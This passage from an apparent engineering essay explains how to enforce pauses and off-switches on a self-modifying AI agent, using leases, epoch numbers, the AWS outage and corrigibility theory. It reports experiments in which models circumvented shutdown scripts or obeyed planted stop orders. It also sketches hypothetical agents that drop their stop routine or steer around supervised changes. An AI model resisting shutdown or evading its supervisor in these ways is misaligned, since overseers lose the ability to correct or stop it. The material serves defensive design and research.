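where D is the list of bad versions, s(r) is the security number of r, and m is the lowest number the operator accepts. Say that versions 37 and 38 have the number 3, and versions 39 to 41 have the number 4. At first the staff leave m at 3, because the fix in version 39 may itself be faulty and they may need version 38 again. Once version 39 has proved stable, they raise m to 4, and the supervisor refuses version 38 from then on. If version 40 has some other serious fault, they add it to D. Version 39 remains available, and the supervisor can check all this in an instant.

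The supervisor must keep the list D and the minimum m where the agent cannot edit them. If they were in the agent's repository, restoring version 39 would also restore that version's shorter list. An attacker could use the shorter list to go back another step, and repeat this until they reached the version with the hole. Joyner and colleagues call this unzipping. They also describe an attacker who sets the minimum to its highest possible value. If a self-changing system did this, even by mistake, the operator would have no earlier version to restore.

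Version 38 may still be the only version that works during an incident. Two people could then agree to override the rule, restore version 38 with the refund tool turned off, and record a deadline for replacing it.

### Exceptions as a way round the freeze

Sceptics can object that every emergency fix looks justified to the person making it. Version 42 does repair a real fault, so a busy manager might approve it as an emergency fix. After ten such exceptions, the system would have changed ten times while the staff were studying it.

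The first protection is that only people can make exceptions, through a route that the agent cannot use. Joyner and colleagues advise using the normal release system for emergencies, but running it faster, because a system that people rarely use is likely to fail when they need it. So staff can make exceptions through the system they normally use to install software, as long as the agent has no access to it.

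The route must also work when other systems are broken. Cloudflare protected its internal tools with its own products, so a network-wide outage could cut engineers off from the tools they needed to repair it. It has since built backup access for 18 important services. The shop would have the same problem if the manager had to approve exceptions in a chat window that the agent runs.

Each exception should cover one edit, identified by its fingerprint, so that an engineer with permission to patch the refund tool cannot also install a new greeting. The log should record each exception like any other version change, and keeping a reliable record takes little time. *Rebound*, a system for authorised rollbacks described in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025), keeps a cryptographic record of updates and rollbacks. It added less than a second to simple software builds and less than 5% to the build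 time of complex ones, and a query took under 13 milliseconds after 100 releases. Hope would pass 100 releases in about 15 days, so a system like Rebound would need tests with a longer history.

Time limits suit some measures better than others. Permission to install the patch might expire after two hours so that nobody can use it next week for a different purpose. A protective step should have no such limit. If the order that switched off the refund tool expired at two in the morning, the agent could pay customers again while everybody was asleep. An emergency login that expires halfway through a long outage locks out the people fixing the problem.

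This makes the number of exceptions visible, but a manager can still approve a bad one. If the shop needs a second or third repair in the same week, the staff should consider whether version 41 is fit to keep serving customers, or whether to halt it and handle orders by hand.

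## How a pause is enforced, including on changes already under way

Exceptions to a freeze serve little purpose if the agent can make changes without one. Suppose the shop's duty manager orders suggest-only mode at 16:10 on Monday. Software must then refuse every note the agent tries to save to its memory. It must also deal with a deployment program that started installing version 42 at 16:09, which is harder because the program had permission when it began.

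### Where the switch sits

The easiest switch to build is a line in the agent's settings file, `self_change: off`, which the agent's software reads before it applies a change. This switch can fail by accident. A new version may come with a settings file in which the line is back to `on`, and restoring an older version does the same if its files date from before the pause. The agent might delete the line while tidying up, and a background job that read the line before the pause may never read it again.

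A stop order typed into the agent's chat window can fail for a different reason, because the model receives it as text along with everything else in the prompt and may not obey it. The model might finish the current task first, or mistake the order for a customer's joke.

In Ouroboros, the stop command does not depend on the model. Razzhigaev and colleagues describe a private operator channel that requires authentication. The supervisor intercepts the panic command there before the agent handles anything, then ends the agent's process and every process it started. It checks for the command before any media is processed, so a long voice message presumably doesn't delay a stop. Public messages travel by another route and cannot directly trigger a commit, a restart or a shell command.

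Ouroboros's written principles also forbid any agent code, prompt or argument from delaying the panic command. Reviewers can use this rule to reject an edit that would interfere with the command. But the command does not depend on the agent obeying the rule, because a separate program carries out the command. The spending limit is also outside the agent, and the agent's ordinary tools cannot raise it.

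Even if the supervisor is outside the agent's repository, an agent that can run shell commands may be able to edit the supervisor's files when both run under the same user account on the same computer. Razzhigaev and colleagues concede that completely isolating files in their benchmark runs requires a stronger sandbox than conventions about folder paths. The shop could run the supervisor on a separate machine, under an account the agent cannot use. The staff should then list everything the supervisor relies on, including its settings, passwords and clock, and check that the agent cannot alter any of it.

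### One check for every apply path

A pause has to stop changes but let orders through, unlike the panic command, which ends everything. The pause therefore needs a check at the point where each change takes effect.

Ouroboros compares fingerprints of the code taken before and after review, which is a partial model for enforcing a pause. Without the second fingerprint, someone could add a line during the review, and the approval would cover code that no reviewer had seen. The system also cannot record a clean pass if too few of the reviewing models respond.

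Matching fingerprints prove that the edit is the same, but not that the system may still apply it. Suppose the review of version 42 begins at 16:05, the manager orders the pause at 16:10, and the panel approves the edit at 16:12. The fingerprints match, so the change would go into use two minutes after the pause began. The final check needs two more conditions:

apply change c only if F(c) = F(approved version), the current state allows c, and the permission is still valid.

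Here F is the fingerprint.

The same pause check has to cover every way the system can apply a change. In Ouroboros, code changes go through a single commit gate, but changes to memory, the identity profile, installable skills and the choice of model may not, and rollback has a separate recovery path. A pause switch at the commit gate could still let any of these changes through.

It is safer to give only the supervisor write access to everything that shapes the agent's later behaviour than to copy the pause check into each path the agent can use to change itself. With separate copies, an engineer who corrects the check for code may forget the one for memory. When only the supervisor has write access, the agent sends it requests, and the supervisor checks them and does the writing. If somebody later adds a new data store, the agent cannot write to it until a person grants access.

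This makes the supervisor a bottleneck and a single point of failure, so its job should be small. It should check permissions and forward changes, while other programs and people judge whether version 42 is a good idea.

### The AWS failure of October 2025

A program's check can go out of date before the program acts on it. In October 2025, this took down a large part of Amazon Web Services for hours. The software was ordinary automation, not AI, but the case is still useful because one component wrote changes and others applied them to a live service without anyone approving each one.

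The failure was in the records of DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services use. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the directory that turns a name into network addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a component called the DNS Planner, which wrote plans listing the machines that each name should lead to. Three DNS Enactors in separate locations applied the plans independently, so that updates could continue if one failed. Two of them, here called A and B, were involved in the following steps:

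1. Enactor A picked up a plan and checked once that it was newer than the plan in force, which was true at the time.
2. A then ran into unusually long delays and had to keep retrying its updates to several names.
3. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and Enactor B quickly applied one of them to every name.
4. B started a clean-up to delete plans much older than the one it had just applied.
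5. At about the same time, A reached DynamoDB's main name in the region and wrote its old plan over the new one. It did not repeat its check.
6. B's clean-up deleted A's plan because of its age, even though the plan was now in use.
7. The name no longer led to any address, and the damaged records prevented every Enactor from applying another plan. People had to repair them by hand.

The trouble began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October. Engineers traced it to the DNS records within 50 minutes, but customers could not reliably connect again until between 2:25 and 2:40 a.m. Other services took much longer to recover.

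Each Enactor wrote its updates as transactions, which complete in full or not at all. That prevented half-written records but did not stop a complete old plan from replacing a newer one. A second check just before A's write would very likely have caught the problem.

The failure also shows why a pause has to reach the component that applies changes. Switching off only the Planner while A was stuck would have stopped new plans, but A would still have written its old one. After the incident, AWS disabled both the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. It promised to fix the fault and add protections against incorrect plans before turning either back on.

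AWS paused another piece of automation during the same outage. Working machines kept failing health checks because their network settings had not arrived yet, and the automation responded by taking them out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers disabled this automatic response, which brought the working machines back. They re-enabled it at 2:09 p.m.

### Leases, heartbeats and the time a freeze takes

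A pause order can be lost on the network. If the deployment program has permission to continue until it receives that order, losing the order leaves it free to continue. With a lease, permission expires unless the supervisor renews it, so the program stops if a renewal is lost.

At the shop, the supervisor could grant the deployment program a 30-second lease, a permission that runs out unless the supervisor renews it. Every ten seconds the program sends a heartbeat, a short message showing that it is still running, and the supervisor renews the lease in reply. To pause the system, the supervisor stops renewing it. The lease also runs out if the supervisor crashes or the network fails.

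Leases originated as a way to stop two programs from editing the same thing at once. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, recommends giving every lock a time limit, because a crashed program could otherwise hold it forever. Ouroboros also uses a lease to ensure that only one writer works on a project at a time.

How long a change can continue after the order depends on when the program checks its lease. In the worst case, the supervisor renewed the lease just before the manager ordered the pause. Then

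T = L + ε + D,

where T is the time until the last change can land, L is the length of the lease, ε is the error between the two clocks, and D is the longest time between the program's last check and the end of its write. Say the clocks can differ by one second over the lease and a change can take up to 600 seconds.

| When the program checks its lease | Calculation | Latest time a change can land |
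|---|---|---|
| Only before it starts the change | 30 + 1 + 600 | 631 seconds |
| Again before a final write of 2 seconds | 30 + 1 + 2 | 33 seconds |

With a check only at the start, version 42 could go into use as late as 631 seconds after the manager ordered the pause. The second check cuts that delay by 598 seconds, while shortening the lease to five seconds would cut it by only 25.

To keep the final write to two seconds, the deployment program has to do its slow work without touching the running version. It can copy and test the files of version 42 in an unused folder, then change a single pointer that sets which folder the agent runs from. If the lease expires during copying or testing, the program abandons the folder and version 41 keeps running. Changes that convert live data, such as the shop's ledger, are harder to split into slow preparation and a quick final write, and staff may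 have to repair them by hand if they are interrupted.

The 33 seconds also depend on the program running without interruption. Kleppmann describes a program that stalls while it holds a lock, perhaps because the software is clearing unused data from memory. The lease expires during the stall, and when the program resumes, it may carry on with its write without detecting the delay. *Distributed Locking*, an engineering guide that draws on his article, describes this as a gap between the time of a check and the time of use. If the deployment program stalled for twenty minutes after its second check, version 42 could arrive twenty minutes late.

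Another weakness is that a lease relies on the clocks of both the service that grants it and the program that holds it, according to the developers' notes for etcd, a data store that programs use to coordinate their work. An agent that could reset the deployment program's clock could extend its own permission.

### What an epoch number adds

The remedy is for the store that receives the write to check it too. The supervisor keeps a counter, called an epoch number, and raises it at each change of state. Every permission carries the number that was current when the supervisor granted it, and the store rejects any write whose number is lower than the store's own. Engineers who work on locks call this number a fencing token.

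| Time | Event | Number on the request | Number in the store | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16:09 | The deployment program starts preparing version 42 | 17 | 17 | Allowed |
| 16:10 | The manager orders the pause, and the supervisor raises the number | None | 18 | The store has the new number |
| 16:31 | The deployment program recovers from a stall and tries to switch to version 42 | 17 | 18 | Refused |
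| 16:40 | An engineer installs an approved repair | 18 | 18 | Allowed |

The outcome no longer depends on the length of the stall or on anyone's clock. The request at 16:31 would fail just as surely if it were made the next morning.

During a pause, the supervisor has to put the new number into the store directly, a step that ordinary locks don't need. In the guide's example of a lock, one program holds token 33 and stalls, another takes over and writes with token 34, and the store then rejects anything with 33. Documentation from Hazelcast, which sells software for sharing data between programs, describes a similar sequence, in which the new holder passes its higher token to the store. During a pause, there may be no new holder. If the store got the number only from incoming writes, it would still have 17 at 16:31 and would accept version 42.

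The store must also compare the numbers and make the change in one indivisible step. In a database, the command could be as short as this:

```
UPDATE agent
SET    running_version = 42
WHERE  current_epoch = 17;
```

Once the supervisor has raised the number to 18, no record matches the last line, so the command changes nothing. If the deployment program instead read the number first and sent the update afterwards, a pause could occur between the read and the update, and the update could still go through.

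Epoch numbers and leases cover different failures. If the supervisor cannot reach the store to raise the number, the lease still runs out. If the deployment program stalls past the end of its lease, the store still refuses its write. The manager's screen should show "pausing" until every store has confirmed the new number, then "paused".

Some writes get past an epoch number even then:

- **Writes to a place that does not check.** A plain text file accepts whatever a program with access puts in it, and so may the settings page of an outside service. Hazelcast's *Distributed Locks are Dead; Long Live Distributed Locks!* stresses that all of a system's components must take part in the scheme.
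- **Writes that landed earlier.** If the agent saved its advice about retrying refunds at 16:09, the store already has the note. The supervisor has to withhold it from new prompts, or staff have to remove it.
- **Writes with a fresh number.** Much software responds to a refusal by asking for a new permission and trying again. The supervisor must refuse to issue one during the pause, and the agent must not be able to copy the number 18 into its own request.
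- **Writes after a restore.** If staff restore the store from last week's backup, they may also restore last week's number.

Velobot Wiki's *Lease-Based Distributed Locks Without Illusions*, an anonymous set of engineering notes, recommends the label "best-effort lock" for systems with gaps, such as an outside service that cannot refuse requests carrying old lock numbers. Operators could be equally open about the gaps in a pause. If the shop's agent can edit a page on an outside website that it later reads, staff should record that path as unprotected and block it by some other means.

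### What failing closed costs

All these checks fail closed, meaning they block a change whenever they cannot confirm permission. This sometimes blocks a good change, such as a repair the agent tries to make while the supervisor is down for maintenance.

Amazon's outage shows how disruptive this can be. EC2, the company's service for renting virtual computers, keeps a lease on each physical server it manages and has to check in with each server every few minutes. Those checks depended on DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unavailable, the leases gradually expired, and EC2 would not start new virtual computers on any server without one. Customers got insufficient-capacity errors even though the servers were there.

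After DynamoDB recovered, so many servers needed new leases at the same time that attempts expired before they could finish, which added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the managing machines, and every server had a lease again by 5:28 a.m., three hours after DynamoDB's recovery.

Virtual computers that were already running kept running throughout. A pause should likewise let the system's ordinary work continue. If the shop's agent needs a lease to change itself but not to answer customers, losing the supervisor stops version 42 without interrupting orders. If one lease covers both, a fault in the supervisor also stops the shop from taking orders.

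A self-changing agent can usually wait without much loss. During the five hours and forty minutes that EC2 was short of leases, Hope would have missed one or two commits at its average rate. The agent could still cause trouble afterwards if it kept every refused request and sent them all at once. The supervisor can avoid this by discarding requests whose permission has expired, so that the agent has to propose them again against the current version.

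Designers also have to plan for a supervisor that sends invalid replies. Amazon's customer support site could bypass its account-data service if the service didn't respond. During the outage, the service returned invalid data instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers. At the shop, the agent should treat an unreadable reply the same as no reply, and keep serving customers without applying any changes.

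An agent that loses contact with its supervisor should not be allowed to change itself, because staff then have less control over what it does. Worse, if losing contact gave the agent permission to change, any edit that broke the connection would allow every later edit. There is a case for failing open, at least for repairs, since self-repair is most useful when other things are broken, but engineers can still install an urgent repair through their own route.

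Operators can make human decisions fail closed as well. An opinion piece in Gulf News says that OpenAI adopted such a rule for its most severe monitoring alerts. The company pauses the relevant activity unless responders establish that the alert is false within 30 minutes of being paged. On paper, the pause happens even if nobody responds. But the activity can continue for those 30 minutes, which would be far too long if an agent were paying every customer twice. The shop's supervisor could switch off the refund tool at the first alert and give the staff half an hour to decide about the rest.

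### Stopping at a quiet moment

Stopping the refund tool after a payment is sent but before it is recorded can cause a double refund, so the supervisor has to determine when it can safely stop or replace the tool.

Kramer and Magee (1990), in *The evolving philosophers problem*, set out a model for changing parts of a program while the rest continues to run. The condition they wanted a part to reach first is quiescence, in which somebody can change or stop the part without breaking work in progress. The refund tool is quiescent when all of these hold:

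- It has no refund of its own in progress and will not start another.
- It is not in the middle of a job for another component.
- No other component has begun, or will begin, work that needs it.

An idle tool may not be quiescent. The refund tool could be idle at 16:10 because it is waiting for the payment provider, or because the agent has promised a customer a refund and will call the tool ten seconds later. The tool cannot prevent that call, so the agent has to stop starting work that needs refunds, while the tool stays available long enough to finish the work already begun. Switching the tool off first would leave that work unfinished.

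Kramer and Magee separated the general rules for changing a system's structure from the details of what each component does. The refund tool's developer can therefore write one routine that finishes open refunds and accepts no new ones, without knowing what change will follow. The supervisor can run this routine before installing a patch, restoring version 40 or halting the agent.

A pause usually requires much less of the system to reach a safe point than a halt does. To freeze self-change, the supervisor has to bring only the deployment program and the other routes for changes to a safe point, and customers' orders can continue. With the two-step installation, that point comes just before the pointer moves. A halt also has to bring the orders to a safe point, or record the ones it interrupted.

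Quiescence can take a long time to reach, and a badly designed system may never reach it. If the agent is waiting for a manager to approve an order and the manager has gone home, the order stays open until morning. Two components can also wait for each other indefinitely. The operator should therefore set a time limit, perhaps 60 seconds for the refund tool. When time runs out, the supervisor marks any unfinished refund as "unknown" and stops the tool. "Unknown" is much safer than "failed", because somebody would probably reissue a refund marked "failed".

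If an intruder is using the refund tool to steal money, even a 60-second wait is too long. The operator has to cut off the tool at once and accept untidy records.

### Cutting the network and the link to the model

All the controls described so far depend on a working supervisor and on staff knowing every way the agent can apply a change. Cutting the agent's connections is cruder but requires less knowledge of what the agent is doing.

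On 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a blog post with interim advice on agentic AI, pending formal guidance (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). It said organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on autonomous activity immediately (Turner, *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*). The centre warned that ending an agent's own process may not be enough. Operators may also need to restrict the agent's network access quickly and interrupt its communication with the servers that run its model.

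An agent cannot choose its next action without its model, but software that is already running may not need the model. The program installing version 42 is ordinary code and would keep running until it finished, as would a scheduled job that retries failed refunds. The network restriction is meant to stop such programs from reaching the memory store, the repository or the payment provider.

If the shop's agent had a list of substitute models, as the older version of Ouroboros did, it would switch to the next provider when the staff blocked one. The staff would have to block every provider, or route all model requests through one gateway and shut that off.

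The effect of a network cut depends on how much access the agent had. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes the NCSC's four levels of network restriction.

| Level | What the agent can reach | Effect of cutting all outside access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole internet | It stops new outside actions, but staff may not know which services to check afterwards |
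| 2 | An approved list of destinations | It stops new outside actions, and the list shows staff where to look |
| 3 | Only the service that runs its model | It leaves the agent without a model |
| 4 | Nothing outside, because the model runs in the same closed environment | It changes nothing, and the agent and its model can continue together |

Level 4 gives the strongest protection against harm to outsiders, but cutting the outside network does not stop the agent at that level, so the operator needs a separate way to break the link between the agent and the model. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC also advises keeping the agent's own programs, the supporting systems and the model servers apart where possible, which makes that link easier to cut.

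The shop's agent has to reach its payment provider and its customers, so it would run at level 2. Some operators choose level 1. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, allowed internet access in a cyber-security test because it wanted to measure models' full capabilities. A model then used the developer platform GitHub in a way that AISI regarded as a clear real-world sign of risks from autonomy and deception. AISI had left the internet open, so the model had not broken out of a closed environment. Anyone who runs an agent with open internet access depends heavily on being able to close the connection later.

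Cutting off the model also stops the agent from answering customers, so this measure belongs with the kill switch. A pause needs narrower cuts, such as blocking the agent's connections to the repository and the scheduling service while leaving the model, the ledger and the payment provider available. A simple network rule cannot block writes to an address while allowing reads from it. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests proxies, programs that sit between the agent and a service, which can recognise the type of request and hold some for a person's approval.

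Even a read can cause a change. Heaton points out that fetching a web page can trigger a confirmation or a password reset. If the shop had a deployment link that installed the newest version whenever somebody opened it, a rule that allowed all reads would still allow installs through that link.

The NCSC also favours access keys with the shortest workable lifetime, and proxies that add a key to a request without showing it to the agent. Both measures help with stores that cannot check epoch numbers. A key that expires after five minutes works like a five-minute lease. If only the proxy holds the key, the supervisor can end the agent's access by closing the proxy.

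A large system may need many of these cuts. Powerful AI systems run across multiple computers, so there is "no single plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). OpenAI wants to automate the response with "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automation could cut connections faster than a person could, but only those that someone has put on its list.

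None of the cuts recalls a payment instruction that has already been sent, as Gulf News also points out. If the shop's agent asked for a refund just before the cut, somebody has to look for it in the provider's own list before the shop sends it again.

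## Whether a system that rewrites itself will keep its own off-switch

Cutting connections and refusing writes work from outside the agent, but a self-changing agent also writes some of the programs that have to stop. Suppose the shop's agent proposes version 43, which moves refunds into a separate program so that a slow payment provider no longer holds up the chat. A routine that let the supervisor stop this program would slow each refund slightly, so the agent leaves it out. The tests pass and the staff approve the new version, after which the supervisor can still end the agent but can't stop the refund program.

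*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, describes a worse arrangement, in which a program may start a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Stopping the agent then sets off new work.

### What later versions have to inherit

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. They set four requirements:

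- It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports them.
- It preserves people's ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it builds new subsystems or modifies itself.

Version 43 fails the last requirement, although nothing in it resists anybody.

Soares and colleagues also expect resistance to shutdown. They consider an agent that chooses actions using a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. For almost any such function, the agent gets a higher score if it keeps running, so it has a reason to prevent its own shutdown even if it doesn't fear death.

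Penalizing an agent for blocking its off-switch would give it a reason to search for ways of staying on that the penalty's wording does not cover. Soares and colleagues compare such a penalty to a cooling element added to a toaster that burns the bread. They wanted a utility function that gives the agent no reason to resist shutdown.

### Why indifference does not protect the switch

The proposal they examined goes back to Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI would have to take control of the detonator or the person before misbehaving, unless it did not care about the explosion.

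In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, U_N scores normal work and U_S scores an orderly shutdown. After the agent's first action a, its total utility is

U = U_N if nobody presses the button,

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody presses it,

where f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a].

E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability. The term f(a) compensates the agent for exactly what it loses when somebody presses the button. The expected value is then the same whether or not somebody presses it, so the agent gains nothing by making a press more or less likely.

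The trouble appears when the agent chooses whether to give version 43 its stop routine. The numbers here are invented.

| | With the stop routine | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of normal work | 99 | 100 |
| Value of a shutdown before compensation | 50 | −1,000 |
| Compensation f(a) | 49 | 1,100 |
| Value of a shutdown after compensation | 99 | 100 |

The agent scores one point more if it leaves out the shutdown routine, whether or not anybody presses the button. The compensation cancels the loss of 1,050 points that should have deterred it. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds however small the gain and however large the damage. Their agent would not accept "even the slightest inconvenience" to keep its shutdown behaviour while rewriting its code. They report that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs and take bad gambles.

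Indifference of this kind can also give the agent a reason to press the button itself. In another of their examples, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, it calculates a value of 10, because the compensation depends only on the cases in which nobody presses, and those are now all heads.

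Soares and colleagues offer their utility-based agent as a toy model, and today's language models do not compute an explicit utility function. But a self-changing agent can also lose its off-switch because of how it is tested. If no test ever sends a stop order, deleting the stop routine will not lower the agent's scores and may raise them. The gate that Tayebati and colleagues built would allow the deletion, because it blocks only damage that it measures.

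### When an agent has a reason to defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent with a positive reason to keep its off-switch. The agent tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to decide whether to allow it.

Say the agent thinks a change is worth +10 to the shop with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Its choices are worth:

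- Act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switch off: 0
- Defer to a perfect judge: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

A perfect judge allows the good change and stops the bad one, so deferring beats the next best choice by 6 points. If including the stop routine in version 43 lowers the payoff by one point, this agent has good reason to include it.

The advantage shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. The last column shows how often the judge can be wrong, in either direction, before deferring stops being the best choice.

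| Agent's probability that the change is good | Act | Defer to a perfect judge | Value of the switch | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

At a confidence of 0.99, the agent loses more from the stop routine than it gains from the switch, and if the judge is wrong one time in twenty, the agent has a reason to act without asking. An agent that is certain gains nothing even from a perfect judge. In the top row, if the judge is wrong more than 43% of the time, the agent does best by switching itself off.

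A system is sometimes right to ignore the judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off-switch. But a system can be certain and still be wrong, and the shop's agent may grow more certain with every success it saves to memory.

Real judges also approve bad changes more often than they refuse good ones. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If a judge allowed every good change and stopped 13.6% of the bad ones, deferring would be worth 6 − 0.4 × 0.864 × 20, or about −0.9. The agent therefore has less reason to defer to staff who approve out of habit.

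Designers cannot fix this by making the agent as unsure as possible, because it then does less useful work. The game also treats the person as the only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources and then decide for itself. The shop's agent has other sources, namely customers and order records.

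### What an agent may learn from past pauses

An agent can learn to avoid pauses even if it has no view about its off-switch. Orseau and Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely interruptible agents* (2016), which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise. The paper treats an interruption as a temporary, forced departure from a learning agent's usual behaviour. With limits on how often interruptions occur, some off-policy methods still learn the best behaviour for the given reward, as if there had been no interruptions. Off-policy methods can learn the value of one way of behaving while the agent follows another.

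The shop's agent learns from notes and scores instead, but the same difficulty arises. Suppose it has two ways to deal with slow refunds. Changing the refund tool scores 0.9 when the change goes ahead, but staff pause four attempts in ten and the agent records each of those as zero, so the average is 0.54. Adding advice to the greeting scores 0.7, and staff never pause it. Going by its records, the agent would now choose the greeting, which staff watch less closely.

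Razzhigaev and colleagues describe how Ouroboros keeps a register of recurring failures, with a root cause and a structural fix for each. If a register like this recorded every pause as "improvement task aborted", then after a dozen pauses it would list the supervisor as a root cause to fix.

Leaving interrupted attempts out of the average restores the score of 0.9, and keeping the pause log out of the agent's memory helps. But staff do not pause at random, and the four attempts they stopped may have been the four worst, so 0.9 is probably too high. Staff can add the reason for the pause to the tests, so that any version that pays twice fails. The agent then learns about the fault without learning which proposals attract attention.

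Orseau and Armstrong's result does not cover a language model that reads about earlier pauses and plans around them. The result also holds only if the agent has some uninterrupted experience. If staff stop every change to the refund tool, the agent has no outcomes to learn from.

### Training agents not to mind when they stop

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would rather serve customers well until Friday than badly until Friday, but has no preference between stopping on Monday and stopping on Friday. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent will never give anything up to make a shorter or longer run more likely.

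*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley and colleagues, 2025) trained simple agents this way on small grid puzzles. The agents learned to choose randomly between run lengths while still pursuing their goals effectively within each length. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to language models. According to the paper's summary, the average probability that the model would influence its own shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. These reductions are large, but the remaining rates are too high for an operator to go without a supervisor.

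Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to how much a neutral agent gives up. In his example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, giving it time to collect more coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, but a neutral one does so only some of the time and misses the extra coins otherwise. The loss grows with the number of coins that the extra steps would bring.

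The proposal is also limited as a way to pause a system. A week with self-change frozen is as long as a week without the freeze, so Thornley's condition allows the agent to prefer the unfrozen week and act on that preference. Neutrality about stopping also doesn't seem to give the agent a reason to spend resources on a stop routine in version 43.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes instead giving an AI the goal of shutting itself down. If it escaped control, it would shut down rather than harm people. Goldstein and Robinson defend the idea against Soares and colleagues' objection that such a system has a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down.

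### How current models respond to a stop order

Thorstad doubts that the shutdown problem is as general as these proposals assume. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and a request to stop is evidence that carrying on would do harm. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. Thorstad is arguing against the claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe because people could not switch it off. He does not expect critics to dispute that some future systems will resist shutdown in some situations, and that weaker claim is enough to justify a supervisor at the shop.

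He also reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88–95% of runs. Instructing the models to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over every other cut its rate to 2%. Google DeepMind researchers then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from unclear instructions.

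In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models with clearer orders. They inserted stop requests into recorded software work and gave each model a way to verify the operator's signature on the request. Across 63,000 trials, models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on SWE-bench Verified (a set of coding tasks), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% in real developers' sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three settings.

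In a smaller set of runs without the signature check, the compliance rate on Terminal-Bench 2 was 47.5% for Qwen and 23.0% for Fable 5. Fable 5 had complied every time when it could check the signature. Biyani and colleagues also planted false stop orders in files that the models read. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, and Fable 5 obeyed one. If the shop's agent took stop orders from unverified text, a customer might be able to stop it with a chat message.

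In developers' sessions, 60.8% of failures to comply came after the model had confirmed that the order was genuine. Some were mistakes, such as agreeing to stop but choosing the action for postponing. In others, the model put the task first. Kimi K3, for example, treated a budget warning that included an order to stop as a reason to finish quickly. On the two benchmarks, most models that failed to comply issued another task command, so staff who watched only for open refusals would miss these failures.

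Each trial recorded a model's response to a single request, and none tested whether a model would try to prevent the request or leave the switch out of a successor. Financial Express reports that a September 2026 study found that AI agents sometimes interfered with another agent's shutdown in controlled tests, but this does not show that they would resist a shutdown in real use.

### Willingness and enforcement together

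Soares and colleagues want developers to build systems that are willing to be switched off. They think it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a more capable system might get around limits that seemed secure. Developers would have to instil this willingness, confirm that it is there and preserve it through every revision, and no method yet does all three.

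Enforcing a pause from outside assumes much less about the agent's aims than relying on the agent to keep its own off-switch. It works on both hostile and careless agents, as long as the agent cannot edit the supervisor and the staff know about every process it has started. These conditions become harder to guarantee as the agent writes more of the system, and an agent can break them without being hostile, as version 43 does when it escapes the supervisor.

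Operators can combine a supervisor with an agent that is willing to be shut down, and each makes up for a weakness in the other. A willing agent could report that the new refund program has no stop routine, which the supervisor might never detect. The supervisor can store the shutdown rule where the agent cannot remove it, so later versions receive the rule whether or not earlier ones valued it. Ouroboros similarly keeps its principles, which give operators authority over shutdown, rollback and replacement, in a protected core that the agent cannot delete. The system loads these principles for every task, and reviewers judge proposed edits against them.

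Whether a rule in the prompt is followed still depends on the model. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, replacing Fable 5 with Qwen 3.8 27B would have raised non-compliance on Terminal-Bench 2 from 0% to 11.7% under the same protocol. An operator should therefore assume that changing the model could also change how reliably the off-switch works.

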